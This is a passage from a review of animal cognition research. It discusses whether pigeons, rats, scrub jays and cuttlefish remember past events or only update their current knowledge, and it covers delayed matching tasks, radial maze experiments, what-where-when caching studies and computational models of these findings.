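De Corte and Wasserman object that animals know more about sequences than the updating account allows. In one type of experiment, an animal first learns that cue A comes, for example, ten seconds before cue B. It then learns separately that a reward comes four seconds before B. The reward should therefore arrive six seconds after A. Animals seem to expect the reward after A, although they have never experienced the two together. Some researchers say that such animals have a "temporal map".

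Hoerl and McCormack admit that this is more complex than anything in their original article. They reply that the animal still learned each sequence in the order in which it happened, and that associations between events may include the intervals between them. They also doubt that "map" is the right word, because an animal can use a map of space to go to different places, but can use a temporal map only to form the right expectation at the right moment. It could do that without representing any other moment. The reply defends their claim about the order in which animals receive information, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that the animal represents time at all, since the animal seems to have combined two intervals to get a third.

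Perception presents a similar difficulty. According to Viera and Margolis (2019), in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time*, research on how animals perceive the order of events across different senses suggests that they represent at least some relations in time, even if they can't recall the past. Hoerl and McCormack generally reply to arguments from perception that an animal may need to gather information over time to detect something that is not itself about time. They discuss fighting fish that attacked a flickering image of another fish when it flashed about 30 times a second, but not when it flashed more slowly. The fish's visual system must have combined several flashes, but the fish perceived just another fish. This reply works less well if an animal can tell a light followed by a sound from a sound followed by a light, because it is then detecting the order itself. Even so,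 perceiving the order of two events as they happen is very different from thinking about events from last week.

Other critics propose something between updating and temporal reasoning. Keven suggests that animals have "event memories", which are like snapshots of past experience but are not part of a story about what led to what. He compares the jays to a person who remembers where their keys are but does not remember putting them there. Hoerl and McCormack like the comparison but object to the term "event memories". They argue that if someone photographs their keys on a shelf and uses the picture only to find them, the picture represents where the keys are, and we need not say that it represents an event. They also ask how a snapshot with no place in time could guide a bird. An image of fresh worms at site A does not help a bird decide whether to go there unless it also has some indication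 of whether the worms are still fresh.

There may be possibilities other than updating and reasoning. Latham, Miller and Pedersen, in *Mental time travel in animals*, distinguish four ways of representing when an event happened. Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani (2019), in *Updating and reasoning*, point out that a person can describe yesterday as breakfast, then work, then lunch with a friend, without inferring anything about the order. This is clearly not updating, but it isn't quite reasoning either. An animal that could do something similar would remember the past even if it failed every test that required it to work out an unknown order.

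### Could any result refute it?

Updating can explain a great deal because Hoerl and McCormack leave many of its details open. They allow different kinds of information to last for different lengths of time, and do not commit to a particular timing mechanism. When an animal's behaviour depends on a delay it has experienced, they can usually suggest a timer or a learned value that would produce that behaviour.

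For example, male orangutans call in the evening in roughly the direction they will travel the next day, and other orangutans adjust their own movements. Kaufmann and Cahen take this as evidence that orangutans represent past and future times. Hoerl and McCormack answer that the listeners probably hear only how close the male seems to be, and move towards or away from that place, while the male only has to keep a destination in mind. Kaufmann and Cahen accept that some mechanism could produce the behaviour without representing time, but call such an explanation ad hoc. Hoerl and McCormack's explanation fits what the orangutans do, but they devised it after the behaviour had been observed.

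Some results would count against the proposal, however. Hoerl and McCormack would be wrong if animals could regularly work out the present state of something after learning about past changes in the wrong order, and simpler rules could not explain their success. They also acknowledge that regret in animals would be a problem for them, because on their account regret involves understanding that things could have gone differently at some moment in the past. They cite research that reports signs of regret in rats.

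Failure on the order task would be harder to interpret than success. Kelly and colleagues suggest that young children may do badly because they have trouble retrieving the sequence from memory, and ask Hoerl and McCormack to say exactly which errors updating should produce. One such error is treating the last change an animal learned about as the last one that happened. Consistently making this error would be much better evidence for updating than guessing would be.

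Success would not establish episodic memory either. A dog that inferred that the fox came before the owner would have a belief about the past, but it could not recollect the visits because it slept through both.

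## Remembering what happened or remembering what to do next

Suppose a dog watches its owner hide a biscuit under the left of two cups. The owner holds the dog back for ten seconds, then lets it go, and it walks to the left cup. During the wait, the dog may have kept in mind seeing the biscuit go under that cup, which would be retrospective coding. Or it may have kept in mind what it was about to do or what it expected to find, which would be prospective coding.

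Around 1980, decades before the dispute about updating, psychologists began to study which kind of code pigeons and rats use. They wanted to know what information an animal holds while it waits, which is a narrower question than whether animals can think about other times.

### Delayed matching

Much of this research uses a task called delayed matching-to-sample, which Grant and Kelly describe in *Anticipation and Short-Term Retention in Pigeons*. A hungry pigeon faces a row of three keys it can peck. The middle key lights up red or green, and this colour is the sample. The side keys then light up, one red and one green, and the pigeon gets grain if it pecks the colour that matches the sample. At first the sample stays lit until the pigeon chooses. After 10 to 15 sessions of 48 trials each, most pigeons choose correctly at least 95% of the time. The experimenter then starts turning the sample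 off a few seconds before lighting the side keys, so the pigeon has to retain some information during the delay.

A correct choice after a delay does not show what information the animal held during the delay. A pigeon that remembers seeing red and a pigeon that is ready to peck red are both holding something like "red". Experimenters can make the two memories different by training the pigeon to peck a vertical line after red and a horizontal line after green. The pigeon could then hold "red" during the delay and apply the rule when the lines appear, or apply the rule as soon as it sees red and hold "vertical". Either way, it pecks the vertical line and should do worse as the delay gets longer, so neither result shows which memory it held.

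### What the mistakes show

Mistakes are more informative because they can show what is being remembered. In 1964 the psychologist R. Conrad showed people letters and found that they tended to misremember B as V, which sounds like it, rather than as R, which looks like it. He concluded that they had stored the sounds of the letters. Herbert Roitblat used the same reasoning with pigeons in 1980. A pigeon should mix up samples that look alike if it is remembering the sample, and choices that look alike if it is remembering the choice it is about to make.

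Roitblat arranged the pairs so that these two kinds of confusion would lead to different mistakes. For two of his three birds, the samples were orange, red and blue. The correct choice was a nearly vertical line after orange, a horizontal line after red and a vertical line after blue. All three lines appeared together at the end of each trial. After an orange sample, a bird remembering the colour might confuse orange with red and peck the horizontal line, while a bird remembering which line to peck might confuse nearly vertical with vertical and peck the vertical line.

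A pigeon that remembered an orange sample perfectly could still mistake one line for another when choosing. Such mistakes should be about as common after a short delay as after a long one, so Roitblat measured how errors increased as he lengthened the delay from a quarter of a second to 5.6 seconds. In two birds, confusions between similar choices increased faster than confusions between similar samples, which points to prospective coding. The third bird, which had lines as samples and colours as choices, showed no statistically significant effect. Two birds are very few, and Grant and Kelly ask for a replication, though they consider the finding perhaps the most powerful evidence of its kind from standard matching tasks.

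Peter Urcuioli and Thomas Zentall reached the opposite conclusion in 1986 by varying how hard the stimuli were to tell apart. Pigeons distinguish red from green more easily than vertical from horizontal lines, so they should remember colours better than lines, whether they are remembering the sample or the choice they plan to make. Their pigeons forgot more slowly when the samples were colours, while the type of choice made little difference. This suggests that the pigeons were remembering the samples.

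Roitblat objected that a pigeon has to identify the sample before it can work out which choice to prepare for, so hard samples should also hurt a bird that codes prospectively. Grant and Kelly add that the birds with colour samples scored 96 to 98% with no delay, which left almost no room for a higher score. They see no sign that the birds forgot lines faster than colours at the longer delays, where this was less of a problem.

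Pigeons may remember either the sample they saw or the choice they plan to make. In *Interaction of sample dimension and sample-comparison mapping on pigeons' performance*, Zentall, Urcuioli and colleagues (1989) trained 32 pigeons with either two or four possible samples and either two or four possible choice stimuli. A bird that remembers its planned choice should find it harder to keep track of four possible choices than two. With line samples, the birds with two choice stimuli were right 74.6% of the time and those with four were right 64.6% of the time. With colour samples, the scores were 85.1% and 85.2%. The birds seemed to remember the sample itself when it was easy to remember, and to turn it into a plan for the coming choice when it was difficult. However, the researchers analysed lines and colours separately only after their overall comparison had found no significant effect of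 the number of choices.

Other experiments show that two samples can produce the same code, but not what that code represents. Urcuioli and his colleagues taught pigeons to peck a vertical line after either a red or a vertical sample, and a horizontal line after either a green or a horizontal one. They then taught the birds to peck a circle after red and dots after green. When they first tested the line samples with the circle and dots, the birds were right 71.9% of the time if the correct answers followed the earlier pairings, but only 35.4% of the time if the researchers had reversed those answers. The pigeons treated red and vertical as equivalent. They may have coded both as "peck vertical", but Grant and Kelly point out that they could equally have given both a label for that group of samples, which would be a retrospective code.

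### A delay in the middle of a maze

In matching tasks a pigeon usually has one thing to remember on each trial. Cook, Brown and Riley (1985), in *Flexible Memory Processing by Rats*, used a task in which the amount to remember changes as the trial goes on. Their maze had 12 arms radiating from a central platform, with food at the end of each. The rat had to collect all the food without going back to an arm it had emptied. It could do this by remembering either the arms it had visited or the arms it had yet to visit. The researchers let well-trained rats make 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 choices, took them out of the maze for 15 minutes, and then put them back to finish.

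To derive predictions, they assumed that the more arms a rat has to remember, the more a delay impairs its memory. After *k* visits, a rat that codes retrospectively has *k* arms to remember, and a rat that codes prospectively has 12 − *k*. A rat that uses whichever list is shorter never has to remember more than six arms.

| Arms visited before the delay | Retrospective list | Prospective list | Shorter list |
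|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

If rats remember only the arms they have visited, a later delay should cause more errors, and if they remember only the arms that remain, it should cause fewer. If they switch from one list to the other, a delay should cause the most errors after six visits.

Counting errors is not enough to test this, because a rat that has visited ten arms has more opportunities to repeat a visit than a rat that has visited two. Cook and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the delay as

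V₁/O₁ − V₀/O₀

where O₁ is the number of arms the rat chose correctly before the delay and V₁ is the number of times it went back to them afterwards. V₀ and O₀ are the same counts from trials without a delay, divided at the same point.

The effect peaked in the middle, as the switching account predicts. The rats' choice of which arms to revisit also fit this account. When the delay came after four or six visits, they mostly went back to the arms they had visited earliest, as if their memory of those visits had faded most. When it came after eight or ten, the order of the earlier visits made little or no difference. This makes sense if by then the rats were remembering the arms still to come, because a list of those arms doesn't include the order of past visits.

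Rats often go round a maze in a regular direction, and interrupting this routine halfway might be especially disruptive. In a further experiment, the researchers opened the doors in a random order, and the peak remained. They also tested rats after the delay with just two open arms, one visited and one not, so a guess always had a 50% chance of being right. The peak appeared again in the first half of that experiment, but in the second half the rats made too few errors to show any pattern.

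A longer delay complicates the idea of a simple switch. When rats had visited ten arms and then waited an hour, they again tended to return to the arms they had visited earliest. This suggests a retrospective code, although after a 15-minute delay at the same point they had seemed to use a prospective one. Cook and colleagues suggest that rats might translate the list of remaining arms back into a list of visited arms, or keep both lists and use them at different times. The errors fit the second suggestion better, because a rat that remembered only the two remaining arms could work out which ten it had visited, but not which of them it had visited first.

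### Better memory or more caution

A rat might also perform well after a late delay without prospective coding. Near the end of a trial most arms are empty, so the rat has reason to be choosier about which ones it enters. It might remember only the arms it has visited, and remember them less well as the list grows, but make up for this by choosing more carefully.

Cook and colleagues thought that the test with two open arms ruled this out, but two of them were less sure a few years later. In *Evidence for a shift in the choice criterion of rats*, Brown, Wheeler and Riley (1989) point out that a rat may look at one arm and either enter it or turn to the other, without first comparing the two. Suppose it enters an unvisited arm on 9 out of 10 looks and a visited arm on 3 out of 10. If it looks at both equally often, 9 of every 12 entries will be correct, or 75%. Now suppose it becomes stricter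 and enters an unvisited arm on 7 out of 10 looks and a visited arm on 1 out of 10. Then 7 of every 8 entries will be correct, or 87.5%, even though the rat is no better at telling the arms apart, since it also wrongly rejects more unvisited arms.

To measure memory and caution separately, they gave rats a choice after the delay between one open arm and a food cup in the centre of the maze. There was food at the end of the arm if the rat had not yet visited it. Otherwise, pressing the cup produced food. The rats became more inclined to press the cup as the delay came later, which is the growing caution that the rival explanation requires. Their ability to tell visited from unvisited arms did not dip in the middle. If anything, it declined steadily, as expected if the rats remembered only visited arms.

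This weakens the case for prospective coding in rats but doesn't fully explain the results. When Brown and colleagues put the amount of caution they had measured into a model of the test with two open arms, the model did not reproduce the original peak very well. Caution also can't explain why the order of earlier visits mattered after some delays and not others. The researchers called their work preliminary.

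The evidence from pigeons has held up less well. In 1990 Zentall and two colleagues gave pigeons five lit keys, each of which gave a reward once per trial. A delay caused more errors after two or three choices than after one or four, as expected if the birds remembered whichever list was shorter, the keys already pecked or the keys remaining. Grant and Kelly called this the only definitive evidence from such tasks that pigeons can use a prospective code. But a pigeon with a favourite key will tend to peck it first, and may be tempted to peck it again after the delay. If it does peck the favourite first, and is then tested with one pecked key and one unpecked key, the pecked key is certain to be the favourite when the delay came after the first peck, but has only a one in four chance of being the favourite when the delay came after the fourth.

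Gipson, DiGian, Miller and Zentall removed this problem in *Radial Maze Analog for Pigeons* (2008) by making the birds peck the keys in a random order before a test with two keys. The delay then impaired performance equally wherever it came. Zentall offers two explanations in a later review, *Coding of stimuli by animals* (2010). The earlier peak may have come from mistaken assumptions about how to correct the error counts, or the new procedure may have led the pigeons to use a different code. In that case, they remembered both the keys they had pecked and the keys they had not, always five in total, which would produce a flat curve. But the theory can now accommodate a rising, falling, peaked or flat curve, so the shape is useful evidence only if something else limits which codes the animal could be using.

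### Choosing by the expected outcome

There is better evidence that animals anticipate what their actions will bring. Rats that have learned to press a lever for sugar pellets press it less after an experimenter makes the sugar unappealing by pairing it with illness. They do so even in a test where pressing produces no pellets, so they can't be learning from pressing the lever and getting a pellet they now dislike. They must have already learned which food the lever produces.

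Expecting a particular outcome can also help an animal choose correctly after a delay. If a correct choice after red always brings food and a correct choice after green always brings water, pigeons usually learn the task faster and remember better over a delay than if food and water are equally likely after both colours. In one experiment by Kelly and Grant, the feeder lit up after every correct choice but contained food after only one of the two samples. Pigeons learned this task in an average of 15.4 sessions, compared with 24.6 when the outcome was unrelated to the sample.

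This effect explains an earlier result that had looked like evidence of intentions. In 1981 Werner Honig and Edward Wasserman found that pigeons remembered much better over a delay when the first colour alone told them whether to peck than when they also had to see which line came next. The birds might have been remembering an intention, "peck" or "don't peck", but the colour also told them whether food was coming. When Urcuioli and Zentall repeated the experiment with food for every correct response, including not pecking, the pigeons no longer remembered better on the simpler task. The pigeons in the first experiment had probably been relying on whether they expected food.

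*Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, describes a stricter test. Pigeons learn two matching tasks, and in each task one correct choice brings corn and the other brings wheat. The experimenter then swaps the samples between the tasks. The birds have never learned which choice goes with these samples, but they can still choose correctly if a sample makes them expect corn and they peck the choice that has led to corn before.

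Zentall counts such results as prospective coding because the outcome comes after the delay. Grant and Kelly are not convinced that the pigeon has to represent the outcome. A red light that has always led to food may excite a hungry bird, and the excitement may last through the delay and steer its choice without the bird representing the food. Even corn and wheat might excite it to different degrees. Grant and Kelly tested this by using flashes of blue and yellow light as the distinctive outcomes, with food following both equally often. Pigeons learned faster with these outcomes but did not remember any better over a delay, which fits the idea that the memory benefit comes from emotion. Zentall, however, cites several experiments, one of them published by Kelly and Grant in 2001, in which fairly neutral outcomes such as a tone or a light did improve delayed matching.

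### What a backward-looking code leaves out

Zentall concludes that there is evidence of prospective coding when the coming response or outcome is particularly salient, and that retrospective coding is otherwise the usual assumption. But he does not treat accurate delayed matching as evidence of episodic memory, because a pigeon with enough training can follow a rule such as "if the sample was vertical, red is correct" without recalling seeing the sample. He therefore prefers to test animals on a past event when they don't expect it.

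Even a retrospective code need not represent anything as past. A rat could only update its model of the maze, changing an arm's entry from "food" to "empty" each time it ate there, and then avoid the empty arms. If older entries were more likely to fade, it would most often return to the arms it had visited earliest, even though it had no record of having been anywhere. Cook and colleagues note that the two lists contain equivalent information, since a rat that knows the maze could in principle work out either from the other. Both lists could describe where the food is now.

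Prospective coding need not involve foresight. A pigeon can hold "peck vertical" as an instruction without representing the moment, a few seconds away, when the lines will light up. Similarly, a pigeon that holds "red" may have only a lingering trace of the colour, not marked as something it saw earlier. Delayed matching gives the bird no reason to keep track of that, because the same peck earns the same grain whether the red light went off one second ago or four.

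## Tests of memory for what, where and when

An animal that stores food has more reason to keep track of time than a pigeon doing a matching task, because some foods spoil. Scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide spare food and dig it up later, which is known as caching. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) used caching to test whether the birds remember what they hid, where and how long ago.

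### Worms that rot

Clayton and Dickinson gave the jays peanuts and wax worms, moth larvae that jays prefer to peanuts when fresh. The birds hid the food in ice-cube trays filled with sand. The researchers built a different surround of Lego bricks for each trial, so the birds could tell the trays apart.

The jays first learned how long the worms last. In at least four pairs of practice trials, each bird hid both foods, one after the other, in separate trays and got the trays back either 4 or 124 hours later. For the main group, only the worms had rotted after 124 hours.

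In later trials, a bird hid the two foods 120 hours apart. It hid the first in one half of a tray while a clear cover blocked the other half, then hid the second in the other half. Four hours after that, it could search both halves. The worms had therefore been hidden for 4 hours if the bird hid them second, and for 124 hours if it hid them first. Since 120 hours is exactly five days, the bird could not use the time of day to tell which type of trial it was in.

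The birds had one training trial of each kind and then one test of each kind. Before the test searches, the researchers removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the jays could not see or smell where the food had been. The observer who recorded the searches did not know which treatment the bird had received earlier.

Jays might also turn to the peanuts after 124 hours because they forget worms faster than peanuts. To check this, the researchers replaced a second group's worms with fresh ones before every search, so these birds never learned that worms rot. For a third group, the worms were missing after 124 hours, as if another animal had stolen them.

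| Group | Worms after 124 hours in training | First search, worms 4 hours old | First search, worms 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Rotten | 80% worm side | All peanut side |
| Replenish | Fresh | All worm side | All worm side |
| Pilfer | Missing | All worm side | 71% worm side, 29% peanut side |

The groups were small. The researchers left out six of the 23 birds that had not hidden both foods in the tests, and the 80% in the Degrade group was four birds out of five. Total searches followed much the same pattern as first searches. The Replenish birds searched the worm side less after the long delay than after the short one, but they still preferred it to the peanut side, so forgetting alone does not explain why the Degrade birds switched.

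A Degrade bird could have passed the test with a simpler strategy, searching wherever it had last hidden food, because in both trials the better food was the one it had hidden more recently. The two training trials might have taught it this strategy, but the practice trials would not have, because in those it hid both foods at about the same time. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports that later experiments ruled out a related explanation, that the birds were responding to how familiar each site seemed.

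### Content, structure and flexibility

Clayton and her colleagues later proposed three criteria for episodic-like memory, which Davies and Clayton (2024) set out in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* The first, content, requires the animal to recall what happened, where and when. The second, structure, requires these elements to form a single representation. The third, flexibility, requires the animal to store the information in a form that leaves open how the animal will use it.

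The 1998 experiment mainly concerned content. Davies and Clayton cite a later experiment as evidence of structure. In that experiment, jays searched correctly even when two caching events involved the same food and place and differed only in when they happened.

The best evidence of flexibility comes from an experiment in which jays filled a new tray on each of three days, with peanuts in one half and crickets in the other. They had reason, from earlier experience, to expect crickets to be fresh after three days. They got the first tray back on day 4 and the second on day 5, and found rotten crickets in both. When they got the third tray on day 6, they searched less for crickets than for peanuts.

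The jays had filled the third tray before they had any reason to avoid its crickets, so they can't have decided then to leave them alone. They must have remembered something that they could later combine with what they learned about the crickets in the other trays. Their situation resembles that of the imagined dog that learns how fast meat spoils after it has already buried some. Searching the most recent store would not have helped them choose between peanuts and crickets, because both foods in each tray were the same age.

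Suddendorf and Corballis also suggested that jays might remember worms especially well at first because they like them, but that this memory becomes inaccurate over a long delay. But *Why might animals remember?* notes that in a different experiment, jays learned to search for worms after a long interval and not after a short one, which a fading memory would not lead them to do.

Worsfold and colleagues tried to test the fading-memory explanation by adding two trays in which the jays had hidden nothing. A bird that had forgotten where its food was should search all four trays, while a bird that remembered should go to the nuts. But only four of the 11 jays completed both tests, too few for even a perfectly consistent difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance in the paired comparisons.

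### When, or how long ago?

*Elements of episodic-like memory in animal models* (Crystal, 2009) describes how Babb and Crystal adapted the jay experiment for rats, using a maze with eight arms. A rat first visited four open arms and found ordinary pellets in three and chocolate pellets in the fourth. After a delay it returned to find all eight arms open, with ordinary pellets in the four new ones. The chocolate arm held chocolate again only if the delay had been long. The chocolate was in a different arm on each trial, and the rats learned to return to the chocolate arm more often after the long delay.

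In a further experiment, the researchers used several flavours and made one unappealing. The rats then avoided the arms where that flavour would return but kept going back to arms with other valued flavours. They seemed to remember which flavour had been where, not just that an arm had contained something good.

A rat in such an experiment might rely on the time of day. To prevent this, Babb and Crystal always held the first visit at the same time of day and used delays of 1 hour and 25 hours, so that the second visit came at the same time of day after either delay. The rats still learned when to return to the chocolate. They could have done so by timing the delay or by knowing whether the first visit was that day or the day before.

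Roberts and colleagues tested whether rats remember when they found food or only how long ago they found it. For one group, only the time of day of the first visit predicted whether the special food would return, while for the other, only the length of the delay did. Only the delay group learned the task. Roberts and colleagues concluded that rats may know how much time has passed since an event without remembering when it happened.

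This matters because Tulving's first definition of episodic memory referred to "temporally dated" events, and a simple internal timer can measure a delay without recording when an event happened. Crystal replies that rats may store the time of an event but learn more readily from the delay when both are available. Zentall describes a later experiment in which the chocolate returned in the morning but not in the afternoon, and rats went back to it more often in the morning. But the second visit came only two minutes after the first, so a rat could have used the current time of day without remembering when the first visit took place. Zentall adds that other experiments have ruled out alternative explanations.

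The information an animal learns to respond to may also differ from the information its brain stores. Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering the "when"*, distinguish two ways in which a brain could represent the time of an event. With an age code, the neural activity that accompanies recall changes as the memory gets older, like a label that changes from "two days ago" to "three days ago". With a timestamp, the activity stays the same, and the brain works out the event's age by comparing the timestamp with the present. Either code could let an animal respond correctly to a delay. The researchers think it may be almost impossible to tell from behaviour which code an animal uses, unless an experimenter can also manipulate the internal process that marks time or record from the brain.

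### Memories in pieces

An animal can know what, where and when without storing them together. In an experiment that Zentall describes, pigeons learned to report which stimulus they had seen, where it had been and how long ago it had appeared. If a bird stores these elements as a single memory, it should tend to remember both or neither when asked about two of them in a row, but the pigeons' answers did not fit this pattern. Other experiments have found signs that rats, scrub jays and monkeys do integrate the elements.

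Some tasks are much harder for an animal that stores the elements separately. Suppose crickets are good only while fresh, and berries only once they have had time to ripen. A bird that stores the food and its age separately might give each a score, add the two scores and dig if the total is high enough. It would need high totals for new crickets and old berries, and low totals for old crickets and new berries. This is impossible, because both pairs of totals contain the same four scores and so must have the same sum.

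Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated a task with this structure. Simulated agents got at most three of the four cases right when their memories kept content and age separate and fed both directly into the choice of action, but could learn all four when their memories combined the two. An animal that learned such a task must therefore combine content and age at some point, though it could do so when choosing an action rather than when storing the memory.

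Not every species does well even on the basic test. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees found food by associating it with particular locations. In a different task, great apes chose between frozen juice, which they liked best but melted, and food that kept. Only some seemed to learn that the juice was worth choosing after a short delay but not a long one. Davies and Clayton point out that studies of most species have concentrated on content, and that there is little evidence of integrated structure or flexible use outside the jays.

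### Cuttlefish

Cuttlefish are molluscs and have no hippocampus, the structure damaged in Jon and the other amnesic patients. But Jozet-Alves and colleagues reported in 2013 that cuttlefish could remember what they had eaten, where and how long ago. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021), Schnell, Clayton and colleagues asked whether this ability declines in old age, as episodic memory does in people. They tested six cuttlefish aged 10 to 12 months and six aged 22 to 24 months, close to the end of their lives.

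Each cuttlefish was first offered live shrimp and pieces of prawn meat to find out which it preferred. It then learned that the less preferred food was available again one hour after a meal, but the preferred food only after three hours. In the test, the researchers moved the two foods to new places every day and marked each place with an identical black and white square. The cuttlefish ate once, then could feed again after either one hour or three. They had to approach a square before any food appeared, so they could not choose by sight or smell.

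Both age groups did about equally well overall, and the older animals were quicker to reach the criterion of eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials. The criterion is not very strict, because an animal that guessed would get at least eight of any given ten choices right about 5.5% of the time, and longer testing would give it more chances to do so.

Schnell and colleagues also gave cuttlefish a task in which the locations never changed. One place provided breakfast, another lunch and a third dinner, at the same times every day. This task also involves what, where and when, but an animal can learn the timetable gradually. The researchers called the memory required "semantic-like". In the test with changing locations, the cuttlefish had to use information from that day's first meal. Octopuses have done less well in similar experiments, where six out of seven relied on simpler strategies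 than tracking when their preferred food was available.

### Right answers without recollection

Zentall knows when and where the Declaration of Independence was signed but does not remember the signing. Similarly, an animal that must use information from a single event may know the facts without recalling the event, as the updating account proposes for the jays.

Repeated training makes this more likely, because the animal can learn a rule and prepare its answer in advance. Kanakis, Morris and Gobbo (2025), in *Modelling of What‐Where‐When Everyday Memories in Rats*, trained 12 rats to find two flavours of food in an arena with six bowls of sand. After the rats ate both, one flavour became available again after 10 minutes and the other after 3 hours. At first the rats chose between the two locations at random, but over 24 days they learned where to go after each delay. In the last two sessions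 the researchers left out the 10-minute trial, and the rats still chose correctly after 3 hours, so they were not just alternating.

This is good evidence that the rats tracked the delay. But each flavour stayed in the same place, so a rat could have learned "this bowl soon after eating, that bowl much later" without recalling that morning's meal. Such a rule would not be enough for the jays, which had new trays, or the cuttlefish, whose food locations changed. These animals also had to retain something from the latest event, but it might have been only a fact, such as where the shrimp is today.

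The test can also miss episodic memories, so an animal that fails it might still remember events. Zentall notes that he may vividly remember meeting someone without knowing when or even where it happened. According to Davies and Clayton, people sometimes use conscious recollection to solve these tasks but fail some of them altogether, and doing well on one kind of test does not necessarily predict doing well on another.

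### Simulated jays

Any explanation of the jays' success needs a mechanism by which a memory carries information about its age. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built such a mechanism from simple associative learning. When a simulated jay hides a cricket, it links the look and position of the tray to the idea of a cricket. The link starts in the first of seven memory layers and moves to later layers as it gets older. The first four layers cover one day each, and the next three cover days 4 to 7, days 7 to 15 and everything after that.

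When the bird sees the tray again, the link becomes active in whichever layer it has reached. Each combination of food and layer has a value, *v*, which represents how fresh the bird expects that food to be at that age. If the bird digs up the food, it changes the value by

α(*f* − *v*)

where *f* is 1 for fresh food and 0 for rotten food, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the value for three-day-old crickets starts at 1 and α is 0.5. One rotten cricket lowers it to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.25, while the value for three-day-old peanuts stays at 1.

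This is enough to explain the three-tray experiment. The bad crickets in the first two trays lower the value of three-day-old crickets in general. When the bird sees the third tray, its memory of the crickets there has reached the same layer, so the bird is less inclined to dig for them. It does not have to reason about how crickets decay or think back to the day it hid them. The moving link has the same function as the timer in the updating account, and the changing value connects the timer to what the bird has learned about each food.

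The simulated bird also overwrites its memories to some extent. If it hid peanuts in a tray on day 1 and again on day 3, the second link would replace the first, and the bird would have no record of hiding peanuts there twice. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner accept that their model has episodic-like memory, but they do not think it is capable of conscious recollection or mental time travel.

The researchers compared the model with 28 published experiments, 11 of them mainly about memory. When they simulated as many birds as the original experiments had tested, about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the main statistical results. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90% did. Without the associative memory, the model did much worse on the memory experiments. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model because the researchers adjusted its settings separately for each experiment. With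 the same settings throughout, the model could not account for how much the results varied between experiments.

The researchers also built a version meant to represent mental time travel. It keeps a record of past encounters with trays, including how hungry the bird was and whether it found food. Before hiding food, the simulated bird looks for past situations like the present one, replays what happened next and uses the outcome to choose a hiding place. This version did no better than the first. But the replay affects only where the bird hides food, which is relevant to experiments on caching for future needs. Both versions use the same ageing links to find food again, so comparing them cannot show whether real jays replay a past event when they search.

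Another kind of experiment could reveal more about the memory itself by testing whether jays apply what they learn about crickets of one age to older ones. In the model, what a bird learns about three-day-old crickets does not affect how it treats five-day-old ones, because those memories are in another layer. A jay that understood that rotten crickets stay rotten would avoid both. If real jays did so, it would count against this version of the model, but not against associative memory in general. In the 2026 simulations, learning about one age also carried over to another when the neural codes for the two ages overlapped.

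### A table that finds shrimp

The simulated cuttlefish in *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (Kandimalla, Wong and colleagues, 2025) has an even simpler memory, a table with one number for each combination of food, hour and location. With two foods, three hours and a grid of 64 squares, the table has 384 numbers, which all start at zero. Each number is an estimate of how rewarding it will be to look for that food at that hour and place. A shrimp is worth 4 and a crab 1, and each meal moves the relevant number a tenth of the way towards the value of the food. The first shrimp at a given hour and place raises the number from 0 to 0.4, and after ten shrimps it is about 2.6.

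For the first 50 simulated days, both foods were available every hour, and the program mostly chose shrimp. For the next 50, shrimp was available only in the third hour. The program learned to go to the crab's location after a one-hour delay and to the shrimp's location after three hours, as real cuttlefish had done.

The program therefore meets the basic content criterion without a record of any particular meal. Its table holds something more like a timetable, because a shrimp eaten on Tuesday and another eaten at the same hour and place on Wednesday change the same number, and nothing in the table shows that there were two meals. Kandimalla and colleagues suggest that searching the table by hour resembles a rudimentary form of mental time travel, but acknowledge that the model cannot be said to have that ability.

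The simulation left out the hardest part of the experiment, so its success does not show that real cuttlefish use a timetable. In the simulation, the shrimp and crab were always in the same two places, whereas Schnell and colleagues moved the food every day. If the shrimp moved, the program would keep going back to the shrimp's old location, because the number there had built up over weeks and one meal somewhere new would add only 0.4. The simulated jays could cope with a new location because they form a new link each time they hide food. They would do so without recollecting anything, so even success with changing locations does not show that an animal recalls the event.

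## Unexpected questions about unrehearsed events

Most people can answer when asked what they ate last night, although they made no effort to memorise the meal. They usually think back to the evening and recall other details too, such as who was there. Zentall uses this question to explain what experiments on animal memory should look for. He adds that a correct answer does not always come from remembering the meal. Someone may say "pizza" because yesterday was Monday and they always have pizza on Mondays, much as Jon said he had taken the lift because he always did.

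The jays and rats in the what-where-when experiments had learned over many trials that the details of a meal would matter later. They could therefore have prepared an answer and remembered only that. Zentall's solution is to ask about a detail the animal had no reason to store, when it does not expect a question. Storing such details is called incidental encoding. The animal can't have prepared an answer, so it has to rely on whatever it retained from the event.

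An unexpected question is hard to arrange because an animal must first learn how to answer. Zhou, Hohmann and Crystal (2012) point out in *Rats answer an unexpected question after incidental encoding* that training also tends to teach animals what to expect. Researchers therefore teach two separate tasks. One gives the animal a way to report something, and the other is an activity after which it has never had to report anything. In the surprise test, the animal has to make a report after that activity.

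### Teaching pigeons to report

Zentall and three colleagues tried this with pigeons in 2001. They taught the birds to peck at vertical lines and to refrain from pecking at horizontal lines for four seconds. A red light and a green light then came on. Red was correct if the bird had just pecked, and green if it had not.

The pigeons also saw a yellow light that always came before food and a blue light that never did. They did not have to peck at either, but pigeons tend to peck at a light that signals food, so they pecked at the yellow one and mostly left the blue one alone. In the surprise test, the red and green lights came on after the yellow or blue light. The pigeons tended to choose red if they had pecked and green if they had not. They also tended to choose red after a circle they had never seen before, which they readily pecked, and green after no shape at all.

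An experiment that Zentall credits to W. S. Maki more closely resembles the question about dinner. Pigeons learned to choose red if they had just eaten and green if they had not. In a separate task, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. When the red and green lights unexpectedly followed this second task, the birds chose correctly just over 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

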